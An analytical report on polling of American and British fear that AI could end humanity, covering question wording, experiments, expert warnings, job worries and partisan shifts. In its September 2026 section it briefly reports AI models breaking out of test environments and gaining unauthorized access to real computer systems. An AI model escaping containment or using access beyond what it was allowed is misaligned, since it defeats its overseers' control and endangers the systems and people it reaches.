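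YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* provided the next figures, around the start of September 2026. It reported concern among 61% of liberals, up from 42% in 2023, and 44% of conservatives, down from 45%. Liberals make up roughly a quarter of US adults, so a 19-point rise among them would add about five points to the national total. If nobody else's views changed, the total would have been between 48% and 51%, depending on which 2023 poll is the starting point. That would be the highest in the series, but only a few points above the 45% recorded that spring, a difference that could be due to chance.

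A rise after Mythos would be consistent with both the tracking and ratchet explanations. The rise probably had little to do with the news that September, because OpenAI published its Navier–Stokes solution on the 8th, most likely after the interviews had ended.

### Frequent users were more frightened

If seeing AI improve makes people fear extinction, those who use AI most should be the most afraid. In April 2023, YouGov found that 63% of people who used AI tools somewhat or very often were concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 37% of those who never used them. The two groups were almost equally concerned about nuclear weapons (70% and 69%), so frequent users were not simply more anxious about everything.

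Self-rated knowledge of AI shows a similar pattern. In the late-2024 survey, when concern about extinction was at its lowest, Nanji reported that 49% of those who said they knew a great deal about AI were concerned. Gallup found roughly the reverse that year for general worries about AI's effects, with more knowledgeable people less concerned. People who take AI seriously may well expect it to be useful at work and also think it could cause a catastrophe. In June 2025, 51% of people who used AI at least weekly expected it to have a positive effect on society, and 27% a negative one.

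Age probably accounts for part of the difference between users and non-users. In April 2023, 60% of adults under 30 were concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 30% of those aged 65 and over. Young people use AI more, but they were also far more concerned about human extinction from any cause (62% against 29%). When Pew asked about general unease with AI that summer, older people were more worried. The group most worried about AI may therefore differ depending on the question.

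These comparisons show who worries more, but not when worry rises or falls. Frequent users could be more afraid than other people at every stage without becoming more afraid each time a new model appears. To test that, a pollster would need to follow the same users through both a jump and a lull in AI progress.

### How comparable the readings are

YouGov kept the question's basic wording the same, but some surveys covered all US adults and others only citizens. This difference has little effect on the results because noncitizens are fewer than one in ten US adults. Even if their level of concern differed from that of citizens by 20 percentage points, leaving them out would change the total by less than two points.

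A more serious worry is that earlier questions in a survey can influence later answers. In the first poll, respondents had just answered a question about pausing AI development that mentioned "profound risks to society and humanity". Critics suggested that this had primed people to be afraid, so YouGov ran a second poll within days. It moved the question about a pause to the end, dropped one about machines overtaking human intelligence, and asked about AI alongside eight other possible causes of extinction. It also skipped the question about concern for the 10% of respondents who said that extinction by AI was impossible. The result was again 46%.

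This is reassuring, but YouGov made all the changes at once, and some of their effects could have canceled out. Excluding people who think extinction by AI is impossible should lower the figure, if it has any effect. Asking people to think about the end of humanity before mentioning AI might raise it.

In spring 2026, the extinction question came last of the 30 that YouGov published. Respondents had already answered questions about deepfakes, harmful weapons, chatbots that encourage self-harm, and whether to trust AI with decisions about deadly force. The November 2023 figure came from one of YouGov's short daily polls. If a long list of dangers makes people more fearful, the 45% is a little too high compared with the earlier figures, and the questionnaire explains some of the recovery since 2023. The June 2025 survey also covered many possible harms, so this is less of a problem when comparing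 the figures from before and after the GPT-5 lull.

The second April 2023 poll also shows how readily people say they are concerned about extinction. A quarter of respondents were at least somewhat concerned about an alien invasion ending humanity, and 10% were concerned about all nine causes on the list. AI ranked fifth, behind nuclear weapons and world war (66% each), a pandemic (53%) and climate change (52%). Some respondents in YouGov's series would presumably say they were concerned about almost any catastrophe a pollster named. They raise the overall level of concern, but shouldn't much affect how it changes over time unless their share varies between samples.

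Naming a cause can raise the share of people who say they are concerned about human extinction. When YouGov asked about the end of the human race without giving a cause, 43% were concerned, slightly fewer than the 46% who were concerned about AI causing it, even though the broader question includes the narrower one. In early 2026, YouGov found 41% concerned about "a technology" ending the human race and, a few weeks later, 45% concerned about AI doing so. Neither gap is large enough to rule out chance, but both are in the direction psychologists would expect, because a specific story is easier to imagine than a general category.

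### What "concerned" can mean

When people say they are "concerned about the possibility" of extinction, their answer can reflect how likely it seems or how terrible it would be. Someone who puts the chance at 1% may be very concerned because everyone would die, while someone who thinks extinction is quite likely may have accepted it. News of AI progress can change how likely extinction seems, but not how bad it would be. The question may therefore be a poor way to detect reactions to news, since many people's answers depend on the severity of the outcome.

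Rethink Priorities (2023), a research organization, polled 2,444 US adults on 14 April 2023 to replicate and extend YouGov's first poll. About 9% thought AI would be at least moderately likely to cause human extinction within 10 years, and 22% within 50 years. Both figures are far below YouGov's 46% from the same month.

YouGov's question also has no deadline. Someone who expects AI to destroy humanity in 300 years can answer "very concerned", and so can someone who expects it next year. This may be the question's biggest weakness as a test of whether concern follows progress. A jump like GPT-4 plausibly makes dangerous AI seem nearer without making it seem more likely in the end, and a lull makes it seem further off. People could revise their expectations by decades and still give the same answer. Deadlines do affect how people answer. In YouGov's second poll, 18% thought the human race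 was at least somewhat likely to end within a decade, from any cause, and 51% within a thousand years.

### Britain before and after ChatGPT

YouGov's American series began after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, so it cannot show whether they raised concern about extinction. But YouGov has asked Britons since 2016 to choose up to three likely causes of human extinction. YouGov (2023) reported that 5% chose robots or AI in 2016, 7% in February 2022, and 17% about 15 months later. No other cause on the list gained over those 15 months, so a general rise in pessimism doesn't explain the increase.

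The increase was large, but the share of Britons expecting an extinction event in their own lifetime stayed at around one in ten. ChatGPT and the warnings that followed it seem to have changed which catastrophe people thought of more than how likely they thought a catastrophe was. A question that allows three choices is well suited to detecting this kind of change, since AI can move up the list without anyone becoming more afraid overall.

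Support for preparing against AI was growing well before ChatGPT and grew faster afterwards. The share of Britons who thought the government should have realistic contingency plans for threats from robots and AI rose from about 27% in 2016 to about 44% in 2022, an average of about three points a year. It then rose 20 points in little more than a year, reaching 64% in 2023. People who wanted a contingency plan for AI did not necessarily think AI was a likely cause of extinction, since 62% wanted one for meteorites too.

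Answers to another question suggest that the new level held for at least a few months. In the spring of 2023, YouGov asked Britons what they first thought of when AI came up, and 17% said risks to human survival. YouGov's *Public attitudes on artificial intelligence tend to be neutral to pessimistic* put the figure at 18% in November, in the week of the British government's AI Safety Summit. It had barely risen, although the summit had filled the news with talk of catastrophe. About half of Britons thought first of everyday effects, such as those on jobs.

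In December 2025, four months after GPT-5 and still in the lull that followed it, YouGov found that 75% of Britons were concerned that AI could eventually pose a threat to humanity. 29% were very concerned and 45% somewhat concerned (the total differs because of rounding). Concern was clearly still widespread. But the 75% doesn't show that British fear more than quadrupled from the 17% found in 2023, because "could eventually pose a threat" is a much weaker statement than "most likely to cause extinction". A person can agree that AI might threaten humanity, as a war or a new disease might, without expecting extinction.

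### The wording sets the level

The least leading way to ask about extinction is with an open-ended question. In *British public perception of existential risks*, Elsey and Moss (2024) asked 1,452 British adults to write down the three things most likely to wipe out humanity in the next 100 years. After the sample was weighted to match the population, 9% named AI. Climate change came up most often (58%), followed by nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction (42%) and pandemics (37%). Elsey and Moss cite earlier work by the Existential Risk Observatory that used the same kind of question and found that about 7% of American and 11% of Dutch respondents named AI.

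Among the polls of the past few years, the share of people who appear to fear AI depends mostly on how much the question does for them:

| What respondents did | Country and date | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Wrote AI in as one of three likely causes of extinction | Britain, July–August 2024 | 9% |
| Picked AI from a list, up to three choices | United States, August 2025 | 16% |
| Picked AI from a list, up to three choices | Britain, 2023 | 17% |
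| Said they were concerned that AI will end the human race | United States, March–April 2026 | 45% |
| Said they were concerned that AI could eventually threaten humanity | Britain, December 2025 | 75% |

The gap between writing AI in and picking it from a list is larger than it looks, because people wrote in more causes than they picked. Nearly everyone in the open survey named three causes, and AI made up about 3% of the answers. In YouGov's American poll, people picked only about two causes each, and AI made up nearly 8% of their choices, more than double its share in the open survey.

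Elsey and Moss offer two possible reasons. People may not think of AI by themselves but find it plausible once somebody mentions it. Or they may think of it but leave it out, because writing "killer robots" in a survey feels silly until the pollster has shown that it is an acceptable answer. The first explanation leaves more room for news to matter. If many people find AI extinction plausible but rarely think about it, a dramatic story can bring it to mind, and they can forget it again in a quiet year, without changing what they believe. A series of open-answer surveys would be the natural way to look for this, but the existing ones come from different countries and organizations.

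Nearly all of the increase in fear across these polls comes from changes in the questions. The share went from 9% in 2024 to 16% in August 2025, 45% the next spring, and 73% in September 2026, when Quinnipiac University asked about concern over a potential threat to human survival. Over the same two years, the share in YouGov's polls, which repeated the same question, rose from 36% to perhaps 50%.

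## Are people reacting to what AI can do or to warnings about it?

Polls can rarely separate the effect of an advance in AI from the effect of a warning, because advances and warnings usually come together. People who already fear AI speak up when a new system alarms them, and reporters quote them more often when AI is in the news. Survey experiments can separate the two effects better, because researchers can show people a warning without waiting for a company to release a new model.

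### Spring 2023: GPT-4, the letter and the statement

Within weeks of GPT-4's release, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from powerful technologies, published the open letter asking laboratories to pause training of systems "more powerful than GPT-4". Elon Musk signed it, which helped it make headlines far beyond the technology press. Many people must have learned from the same story that a new model existed and that experts found it alarming.

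On 30 May, the Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit, published the extinction statement, a single sentence saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, like pandemics and nuclear war. Popular Science's *Big Tech's latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same* counted over 350 signatories, including Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Critics replied that AI was already doing harm, for example by exploiting workers and using stolen data. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports that 70% of 1,001 US voters agreed with the statement in a YouGov poll that July. But people can agree that a risk deserves priority without being frightened of it.

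The statement's effect is easier to isolate than the letter's, because no new model came out at the same time. YouGov found 46% of Americans concerned about extinction in April, before the statement, and 43% in November. If the warning frightened people, the effect had worn off within six months or was too small for a poll to detect. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), a paper on how to mobilize the public, describes the statement as the most successful attempt so far to get attention for extreme AI risk, but finds little strong evidence that such warnings have influenced the public.

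### September 2026, day by day

The events of September 2026 followed a summer of alarming incidents. OpenAI and Anthropic had announced, about a week apart, that their models had broken out of test environments and gained unauthorized access to real computer systems. More than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies had also called on the US government to pace the technology's development, as BetaKit's *Are AI labs "gambling with our lives"?* (2026) reported. The main events of the following days were these:

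- Thursday, 3 September. OpenAI began a phased release of Astra (Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026)). It was the first model that OpenAI had rated "critical" for cybersecurity. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), this means the model can potentially find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance.
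- Tuesday, 8 September. OpenAI published its Navier–Stokes solution. The same day Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic, announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*.
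- Wednesday, 9 September. By now Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that works on keeping AI under human control, had publicly backed Coxon. He put the chance of human extinction within a decade at over 10%. Paul Christiano, a former head of similar work at OpenAI, joined that company's board and wrote that he expected people to lose control of superintelligence permanently unless safety methods improved. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) described an "online panic".
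- Thursday, 10 September. Forlini (2026), a reporter at *Fortune*, put the views of Coxon's post at over 150 million. In Britain, YouGov was asking people whether AI ending all human life was a realistic prospect (YouGov's *Do you think the possibility of artificial intelligence (AI) ending all human* (2026)).

OpenAI's announcement of Astra was both a boast and a warning, since a "critical" rating means that the model is very capable and dangerous. Coxon's warning was partly a response to progress. In an interview with *Time*, reprinted in The Bhutanese as *He Helped Build Powerful AI at OpenAI and Anthropic*, he said that no single breakthrough had made him leave. He had concluded that "things are speeding up" and were not under control.

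If progress prompts warnings and warnings prompt worry, then worry could follow progress indirectly, even if hardly anyone outside the field notices the progress itself. But warnings also have other causes, such as a new book or a dispute inside a company, so the link between progress and worry is weak.

Hubinger's estimate was not unusual. Axios pointed out that Hinton had put the risk of extinction at 10% to 20%, and Musk as high as 20%. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said the year before that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly". Many people seem to have learned only that week that AI researchers talked this way. Anyone frightened by this was reacting to an old opinion that Astra and the Navier–Stokes solution had not changed.

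### What the September polls found

The polling firm Public First surveyed 2,064 US adults online for *Politico* on 13–15 September, less than a week after Coxon's post. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reported the results. The risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity was "almost certain" to 17% of respondents, "significant" to 20% and moderate to 26%, for a total of 63%. To reduce the risks, 48% wanted to pause AI development, while 31% wanted it to continue. So at least 15% saw a moderate or greater risk but didn't choose a pause, which suggests that some of these answers express general unease more than a firm belief.

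Three other polls that month also found widespread worry:

- CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), published on 18 September, found that most Americans worried about AI models acting on their own to harm people. They wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.
- YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), a poll for *The Economist* on 18–21 September, found that 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans called AI's risks "very serious". If the three groups are about the same size, that is roughly 42% of Americans.
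- YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* reported growing worry in Britain after what it called a "series of warnings" that week.

A Quinnipiac University poll published on 30 September found that 73% of Americans were concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, with 38% very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned. This was the highest figure of the month, but Quinnipiac's March report had no comparable figure. The closest earlier result is probably YouGov's 75% for Britain in December 2025. Americans were more likely than Britons to be very concerned (38% against 29%), but the totals were almost the same, so much of the 73% may reflect the mild wording of the question.

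Quinnipiac did repeat one question, and the answers hardly changed. In March, 55% of respondents expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, and in September 53% did. Mythos, the summer's hacking incidents, Astra, the Navier–Stokes solution and Coxon's resignation all came between the two polls. Tracking, the ratchet and the warning-driven account all predict a rise, so this result counts against all three as explanations of general pessimism about AI. It is weaker evidence about fear of extinction, because people who find AI useful can still have that fear.

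It is unclear whether September's worry lasted. By late October, YouGov's *Britons are concerned about AI* described concerns about privacy and trust in particular, and reported that half of Britons used AI every week. But people can have these everyday worries and be no less worried about extinction than before.

### Awareness was rising before Coxon resigned

Some of the worry that pollsters found in September was already there in August. The Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns to reduce such risks, has repeated its open-ended question about the most likely causes of human extinction in the next 100 years. It counts people as aware of the risk if they include AI among their three answers. About 7% of Americans named AI in its early surveys, and the group later reported 24%. By the end of August 2026, the figure had reached 34%, according to the group's *34% of the US public is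 now aware of AI xrisk*.

With about 300 people in each survey, the margin of error for the latest 10-point rise is around 7 points, so the rise is probably real. However, the respondents come from Prolific, a paid-survey website, and may follow technology news more closely than most people. British attitudes may also have been changing before Coxon's post. Ipsos (2026) reported record anxiety about technology in Britain within days of the post, but the interviews for that global survey had probably ended before the post appeared.

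The Observatory suggests that faster AI progress, the "rogue AI summer" and heavy media coverage may have caused the rise. The summer's incidents are hard to class as either progress or warnings. When an AI system breaks out of a test and hacks a company, people learn both that AI is more capable than they thought and that it can be dangerous, without needing an expert to tell them. Incidents may also have a more lasting effect than an expert's opinion, because a real break-in is harder to dismiss as speculation.

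### Experiments with headlines, forecasts and chatbots

An experiment assigns people at random to see a warning or not, so any later difference between the groups is probably due to the warning. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three such experiments, run between February and June 2024 with 9,300 people in the United States and 1,500 in Britain. A control group read nothing, while everyone else read five news headlines, each with a short opening text. Some groups read only about AI as a threat to human existence, some only about immediate harms such as bias, and some only about AI's benefits. To keep the tone consistent, the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times*.

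The extinction headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe. On a scale from 1 to 5, the average rating rose by 0.28 in the February experiment and 0.25 in the June one. A rise of 0.28 is equivalent to 28 in every 100 people moving up one step and nobody else moving. The June experiment also used a scale from 1 to 10, on which the rise was 0.31, but this was no longer statistically significant after the researchers corrected for testing multiple hypotheses.

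So a few headlines can make AI seem somewhat more dangerous, which supports the view that warnings drive concern. The effect is small, but five headlines are much less exposure than a week of news about Coxon. Hoes and Gilardi did not follow up with people, so their experiments don't show whether the effect lasted until the next day.

The extinction headlines had no consistent effect on how people rated AI's immediate harms. In their answers, people also treated extinction and immediate harms as separate subjects. This could explain why Quinnipiac found so much concern about human survival in September while expectations of harm in daily life stayed flat.

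The headlines about AI's benefits were the closest to news of progress, but the article reports effects only for the extinction headlines. Good news about AI is also different from news that AI has become startlingly powerful. Two other experiments come closer to testing whether progress itself worries people.

In one experiment, reported in *Future Shock or Future Shrug?*, Menon and Zhang (2025) told US adults that AI would cause large job losses by 2026, 2030 or 2060, and gave a control group no forecast. According to ScienceBlog, they surveyed 2,440 people in March 2024, and those who saw a forecast came to expect automation a little sooner than they had before. If people worry more about AI when it seems closer, those given the 2026 forecast should have been the most worried. In general they weren't, and the 2060 forecast, if anything, caused more worry about losing jobs.

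Yet taken together, the forecasts that AI would take jobs did make people more worried about unemployment, and the date they saw made no detectable difference. This is evidence against the reasoning behind the tracking hypothesis, that a slowdown reassures people by making AI seem further off. With about 610 people in each group, though, the experiment could have missed differences of less than 5 or 6 percentage points. People may also react differently to forecasts of extinction, because extinction gives them more reason to care about the date.

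In the other experiment, people used the technology. In *Rage Against the Machine?*, Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (2024) studied 1,041 working-age adults in Britain and found that using generative AI, which writes text and makes images, made their attitudes to AI more positive and did not make them feel more at risk. Seeing what AI can do is therefore not enough to frighten people, at least once they know roughly what to expect. Chatbots were familiar by 2024, so using one was less of a surprise than ChatGPT had been in 2022.

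Studies that ask the same people before and after a warning also tend to find that they worry more afterwards. *The Effectiveness of AI Existential Risk Communication* reports that Americans and Dutch people became more aware of the risk after seeing media items such as a video of Musk's warnings. This is weak evidence, because someone who has just watched a video about AI destroying humanity is likely to name AI when asked what might destroy humanity. Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts showed about 500 Americans written arguments that AI is risky, which changed their opinions only slightly, according to PulseAugur's *AI Impacts survey finds arguments on AI risk sway public opinion slightly*. The size of the change depended partly on whether people answered with a text box, a slider or buttons.

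### An hour of argument at Harvard

On 11 March 2026, about 180 people came to a public event at Harvard University about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Nate Soares, who co-wrote the book and is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued for 13 minutes that sufficiently advanced AI threatens humanity with extinction. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for 35 minutes and raised counterarguments. The audience asked questions afterward.

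Kestin and Soares gave the audience the same survey before and after, and could match the answers of 89 people. They asked for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment if companies developed it largely unimpeded. The average answer rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median rose from 50% to 70%, but this overstates the change, because people chose from seven broad ranges and the median moved up by only one. Twenty-nine people raised their estimate, 6 lowered it and 54 gave the same answer.

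| How much people had heard of the arguments | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

AI did not become more capable during that hour, so progress can't explain the change. The arguments probably explain it, although some people may have raised their answers because they felt the event called for it.

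The audience was very unusual. Before the talk, its members put the chance of catastrophe at about 50% on average. AI researchers who were asked almost the same question in a separate 2023 survey gave a median answer of 5%. People who attend a talk about a book with that title are also probably easier to persuade than most, so the public would presumably change its views less, especially in response to a social media post.

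The differences by familiarity are more useful than the average. If warnings mostly affect people who haven't heard them before, the first wave in 2023 should have had a large effect and later ones a smaller one, except where they reached new people, as Coxon's post plausibly did. The expert group is too small to support much of a conclusion. It had ten members, and only two changed their answers.

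Before the event, however, people who had heard a great deal about the arguments gave estimates no higher than those who had heard only a little. If warnings have lasting effects, the well-informed should have started out more worried. The effects may fade, or the newcomers who chose to attend may have been more worried than most newcomers, in which case the comparison is weak evidence about the effects of warnings.

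### Do people believe the warnings?

The warning-driven account holds only if people take the warnings seriously. Quinnipiac found in September that 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the people who run AI companies. Even so, about half of the respondents to the *Politico* poll thought that AI leaders who said AI could kill humanity believed it. Another 26% thought such statements were marketing to make the products seem more powerful or important.

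These results are compatible, because someone can distrust a company and still believe an executive who says its product is dangerous, which is an odd thing to say about something you are selling. But such a warning can also be good advertising. When Hubinger backed Coxon, Anthropic was weeks from a stock market listing that could value it at $2 trillion, and some people accused the company of using fear to promote itself.

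That accusation was harder to make against Coxon. He told Axios in *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026) that he had left two months before his shares would have vested, so he had nothing to gain from raising the company's value. This may have made his warning more persuasive than one from a chief executive, but none of the September polls compared the two.

### Warnings with and without a jump

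Jumps in AI progress and prominent warnings about AI have occasionally happened at different times. The table sorts earlier polls by whether a jump, a warning, both or neither came between one poll and the next.

| | Few prominent warnings | Prominent warnings |
|---|---|---|
| Jump | ChatGPT's first two weeks: 37% to 38% of Americans more concerned than excited. o3 and DeepSeek: 36% to 37% concerned about extinction | GPT-4 and the 2023 letter and statement: 38% to 52% of Americans more concerned than excited |
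| No jump | Most of 2024: 43% to 36% of Americans concerned about extinction | Extinction statement: 46% to 43% of Americans concerned about extinction. AI Safety Summit: 17% to 18% of Britons thinking first of human survival |

Worry rose clearly only when a jump in what AI could do coincided with prominent warnings. This suggests that the two may work together, with the warning giving people a reason to fear a new system and the system making the warning more believable. AI safety groups have been counting on a similar effect. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in April that they were recruiting people who make online videos, in the belief that rapid AI development would make the public more receptive.

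Older British polls also fit the idea. In 2014, Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk warned that AI could threaten humanity, and newspapers around the world covered their warnings. But the share of Britons who picked AI as a likely cause of human extinction stayed in single figures until 2023, when similar warnings came from people whose AI products anyone could try.

The table is based on only a few comparisons, and some are weak. For example, two weeks may have been too short for ChatGPT to worry many people. The sorting also takes some judgment, because there were warnings about AI in 2024 too, though none attracted as much attention.

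The rise in extinction concern between March and June 2025 doesn't fit the view that people are reacting to what AI can do, because it came without a jump in AI progress. Supporters of the view that warnings drive concern could easily find a warning from those months, but they could do the same for almost any rise unless they decided in advance which warnings count.

The experiments can't show whether warnings depend on progress in this way, because researchers ran all of them after ChatGPT's release, on people who already had some idea of what AI could do. To test it, researchers would need to give the same warning to people who had seen a recent jump in what AI could do and people who hadn't seen one. By 2026 it would be hard to find many people who hadn't.

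## How much of the worry is about jobs, data centers and party politics?

Some changes in opinion about AI followed neither a jump in AI progress nor a prominent warning. Extinction concern rose in the spring of 2025 without an obvious cause, and general unease kept rising among people under 30 while it fell among those aged 50 to 64. These changes may reflect something other than what AI can do, such as fear of losing jobs, resentment of the data centers (warehouses of computers that run AI) being built near people's homes, or distrust of the politicians in charge.

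### Job fears rose while AI seemed to slow down

Pew has asked Americans how AI will affect the number of jobs in the country over the next 20 years. According to McClain and Park, the share expecting fewer jobs rose from 64% in 2024 to 71% in June 2026. The share expecting more jobs was 5% in both years.

It is hard to tell what caused the rise from two readings so far apart, but other pollsters asked in between. The Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) has asked twice about the number of jobs and three times whether workers are concerned that AI may make their own job obsolete. YouGov (2026), polling for *The Economist*, found no significant change between September 2025 and February 2026 in the share expecting fewer jobs. Gallup asks workers about technology in general, and Saad (2026), in *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology*, reported a seven-point rise in a year.

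| Question | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew: AI will lead to fewer jobs | – | 64% | – | 71% (June) |
| Quinnipiac: AI will reduce job opportunities | – | – | 56% (April) | 70% (March) |
| YouGov: AI will reduce the number of jobs | – | – | about 63% (September) | 63% (February) |
| Quinnipiac: workers concerned that AI may make their job obsolete | 24% (May) | – | 21% (April) | 30% (March) |
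| Gallup: workers worried that technology could make their job obsolete | – | – | about 20% | 27% (September) |

Workers' worry about their jobs fell three points in Quinnipiac's polls between May 2023 and April 2025, a period that included the releases of o3 and DeepSeek's model. The fall could be chance, but worry should have risen if it followed model releases. It then rose nine points by March 2026, although AI was widely described as slowing down for most of that time. That rise is well outside the margin of error, even if the margin for workers was 4 points in each poll.

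YouGov's figure stayed flat, so if both pollsters are right, most of the increase came between April and September 2025, and job fears then held steady through the first six months of the lull after GPT-5. If job fears followed perceived progress, they should have fallen during those months. In Marist Poll's *AI Use, September 2025* (2025), 67% of people surveyed in July 2025 said AI would eliminate more jobs than it creates. But they had to choose between that and the opposite, so the figure isn't comparable with the others.

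The state of the economy might instead explain the changes in workers' fears about AI. The share of Americans telling Gallup (2026) that economic conditions were getting worse was 76% in May 2023, 61% in April 2025 and 66% in March 2026, so it fell and then rose, as those fears did. With only two changes to match, that would happen by chance one time in four. The levels also don't match, because Americans were gloomier about the economy in 2023 than in 2026 but less worried that AI would take their jobs.

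Pessimism about the economy is a poor measure of the labor market, though. In the spring of 2023, people were complaining about inflation while unemployment was close to its lowest in 50 years. A weaker market for new hires could have made AI seem more threatening in 2026 without making people more pessimistic about the economy overall. But in every month from January to September 2026, only 1% to 3% of Americans told Gallup that unemployment or jobs was the country's most important problem.

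AI's capabilities could also affect job fears after a delay. A worker may ignore a new model, then start to worry a year later when their employer buys software based on it. Between April 2025 and March 2026, the share of Americans who had used AI for research rose from 37% to 51% in Quinnipiac's polls, and the share who had used it to analyze data rose from 17% to 27%. This kind of adoption continues even when the news about AI is disappointing, which could explain why job fears grew during a lull. However, the share who said AI affected their daily lives "a lot" was 21% in both polls, so many of the new users can't have found it very disruptive.

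### The age groups that grew gloomier about jobs grew more uneasy

Pew asked the same age groups about both job fears and general unease, so we can check whether the fears explain the unease. The table gives the change in percentage points between 2024 and 2026.

| Age | Change in share expecting fewer jobs | Change in share more concerned than excited about AI |
|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | +12 | +16 |
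| 30–49 | +8 | +4 |
| 65 and over | +5 | 0 |
| 50–64 | +3 | −9 |

The four groups are in the same order in both columns. That would happen by chance one time in 24, and some of the differences between the groups are small enough to be sampling error. Still, this is the best evidence that worry about jobs is related to younger and older adults moving in opposite directions.

Expected job losses can't fully explain the changes in unease. Among people aged 50 to 64, unease fell by nine points even though slightly more of them expected job losses, so something else must have reassured them. Among under-30s, unease rose more than the expectation of job losses did, so some of the newly uneasy either already expected job losses or were worried about something else.

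Young adults are also less afraid than people aged 30 to 49 of losing the job they have. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's survey of February and March 2026, 29% of adults were worried that they could lose their job or some of their hours because of AI, which is about four in ten of those who were working. The figure was 44% for people aged 30 to 49 and 29% for those under 30. Yet when the center asked that summer about employment in general, adults under 30 were the most pessimistic, with 69% expecting AI to have a negative effect, compared with 58% of all adults. The younger group may be thinking about jobs they hope to get.

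In the Annenberg survey, Democrats were also more likely than Republicans to worry about losing their own jobs (35% versus 21%). Differences in the kinds of work they do may explain some of the gap, but its size suggests that political loyalties affect people's answers even when the question is about their own jobs.

### Liberals became more afraid of extinction and conservatives did not

Between 2023 and September 2026, the share of liberals in YouGov's polls who were concerned about AI causing human extinction rose from 42% to 61%, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%. Both groups lived through the same model releases, so AI's capabilities alone can't explain why only liberals became more concerned.

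They could still explain part of the change. Suppose that progress in AI made everyone more concerned, while politics made liberals more concerned and conservatives less concerned by an equal amount. Then:

effect of progress + effect of politics = 19 points

effect of progress − effect of politics = −1 point

The solution is a 9-point rise from progress and a 10-point effect of politics in each direction. Politics may not have affected both sides equally, so these numbers only show that concern among conservatives could have stayed flat because two effects canceled out. There is some evidence against a general 9-point rise. Extinction concern among all Americans was about the same in April 2026 as in April 2023, so almost all of the rise would have had to happen in the following five months.

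The most plausible political cause is the change of president. While Joe Biden was in office, the right was more worried. In a May 2023 Reuters/Ipsos poll reported by Business Insider, 70% of people who had voted for Donald Trump thought AI posed risks to civilization, compared with 60% of Biden voters. In Pew's surveys from 2021 onward, Republicans were also more likely than Democrats to be more concerned than excited about AI. That gap had disappeared by June 2025, five months into Trump's second term. *Both Republicans and Democrats are more concerned than excited about AI* (2026) puts the shares at 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats.

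People may worry more about a dangerous technology when they distrust the government that is supposed to control it. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) compares trust before and after the change of president. The figures are the percentages of each party, including independents who lean toward it, with little or no confidence.

| Little or no confidence in | Republicans, 2024 | Republicans, 2026 | Democrats, 2024 | Democrats, 2026 |
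|---|---|---|---|---|
| The government to regulate AI effectively | 70 | 61 | 54 | 74 |
| Companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 60 | 53 | 59 | 65 |

Democrats' distrust of the government rose by 20 points, about as much as liberals' extinction concern did, while their distrust of companies rose by only six points. This suggests that liberals' concern rose more because of who governs than because of hostility to technology companies, though the two are hard to separate because several of the industry's leaders have publicly allied themselves with the president. Conservatives fit this explanation less well, because Republicans came to trust the government more but conservatives' extinction concern did not change. If who governs is the main cause, the gap between liberals and conservatives should narrow or reverse the next time a Democrat is president.

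Liberals and conservatives also seem to respond differently to the same warnings. The research firm Engagious tested the argument that people should worry about catastrophe because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, have warned of it. Its *AI message testing August 2026* (2026) reports that liberals found this fairly convincing and conservatives did not. If the warnings of the past three years had the same effect on the public, they could have widened the gap even without the change of president. Liberals trust AI companies less, which makes the result surprising, though an admission of danger may be most persuasive to people who already suspect the speaker of doing harm.

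Differences in how much people use AI probably don't explain the gap in fear between liberals and conservatives. In March 2026, YouGov (2026) found that very liberal Americans were more likely than very conservative ones to have tried AI (71% vs. 61%), but less likely to use it regularly (18% vs. 28%). In 2023, frequent users were the most afraid of extinction. If that were still true and nothing else mattered, conservatives would now be more afraid than liberals.

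The split is also narrower than the 61% and 44% suggest. In October 2025, Clearer Thinking, which publishes research on reasoning and psychology, combined 16 worries about AI into one score and found that political alignment had no significant effect on it. Early in 2026, YouGov found a gap of nine points between Democrats and Republicans (46% and 37%) on whether a technology would end the human race, though parties should differ less than liberals and conservatives do because they contain many moderates. Associated Press' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) describes worries about AI as crossing party lines. There is also wide agreement about policy. In the Annenberg surveys, 53% of Republicans in the winter of 2026 and 58% that summer thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, under a president of their own party.

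### Opposition to data centers grew on its own

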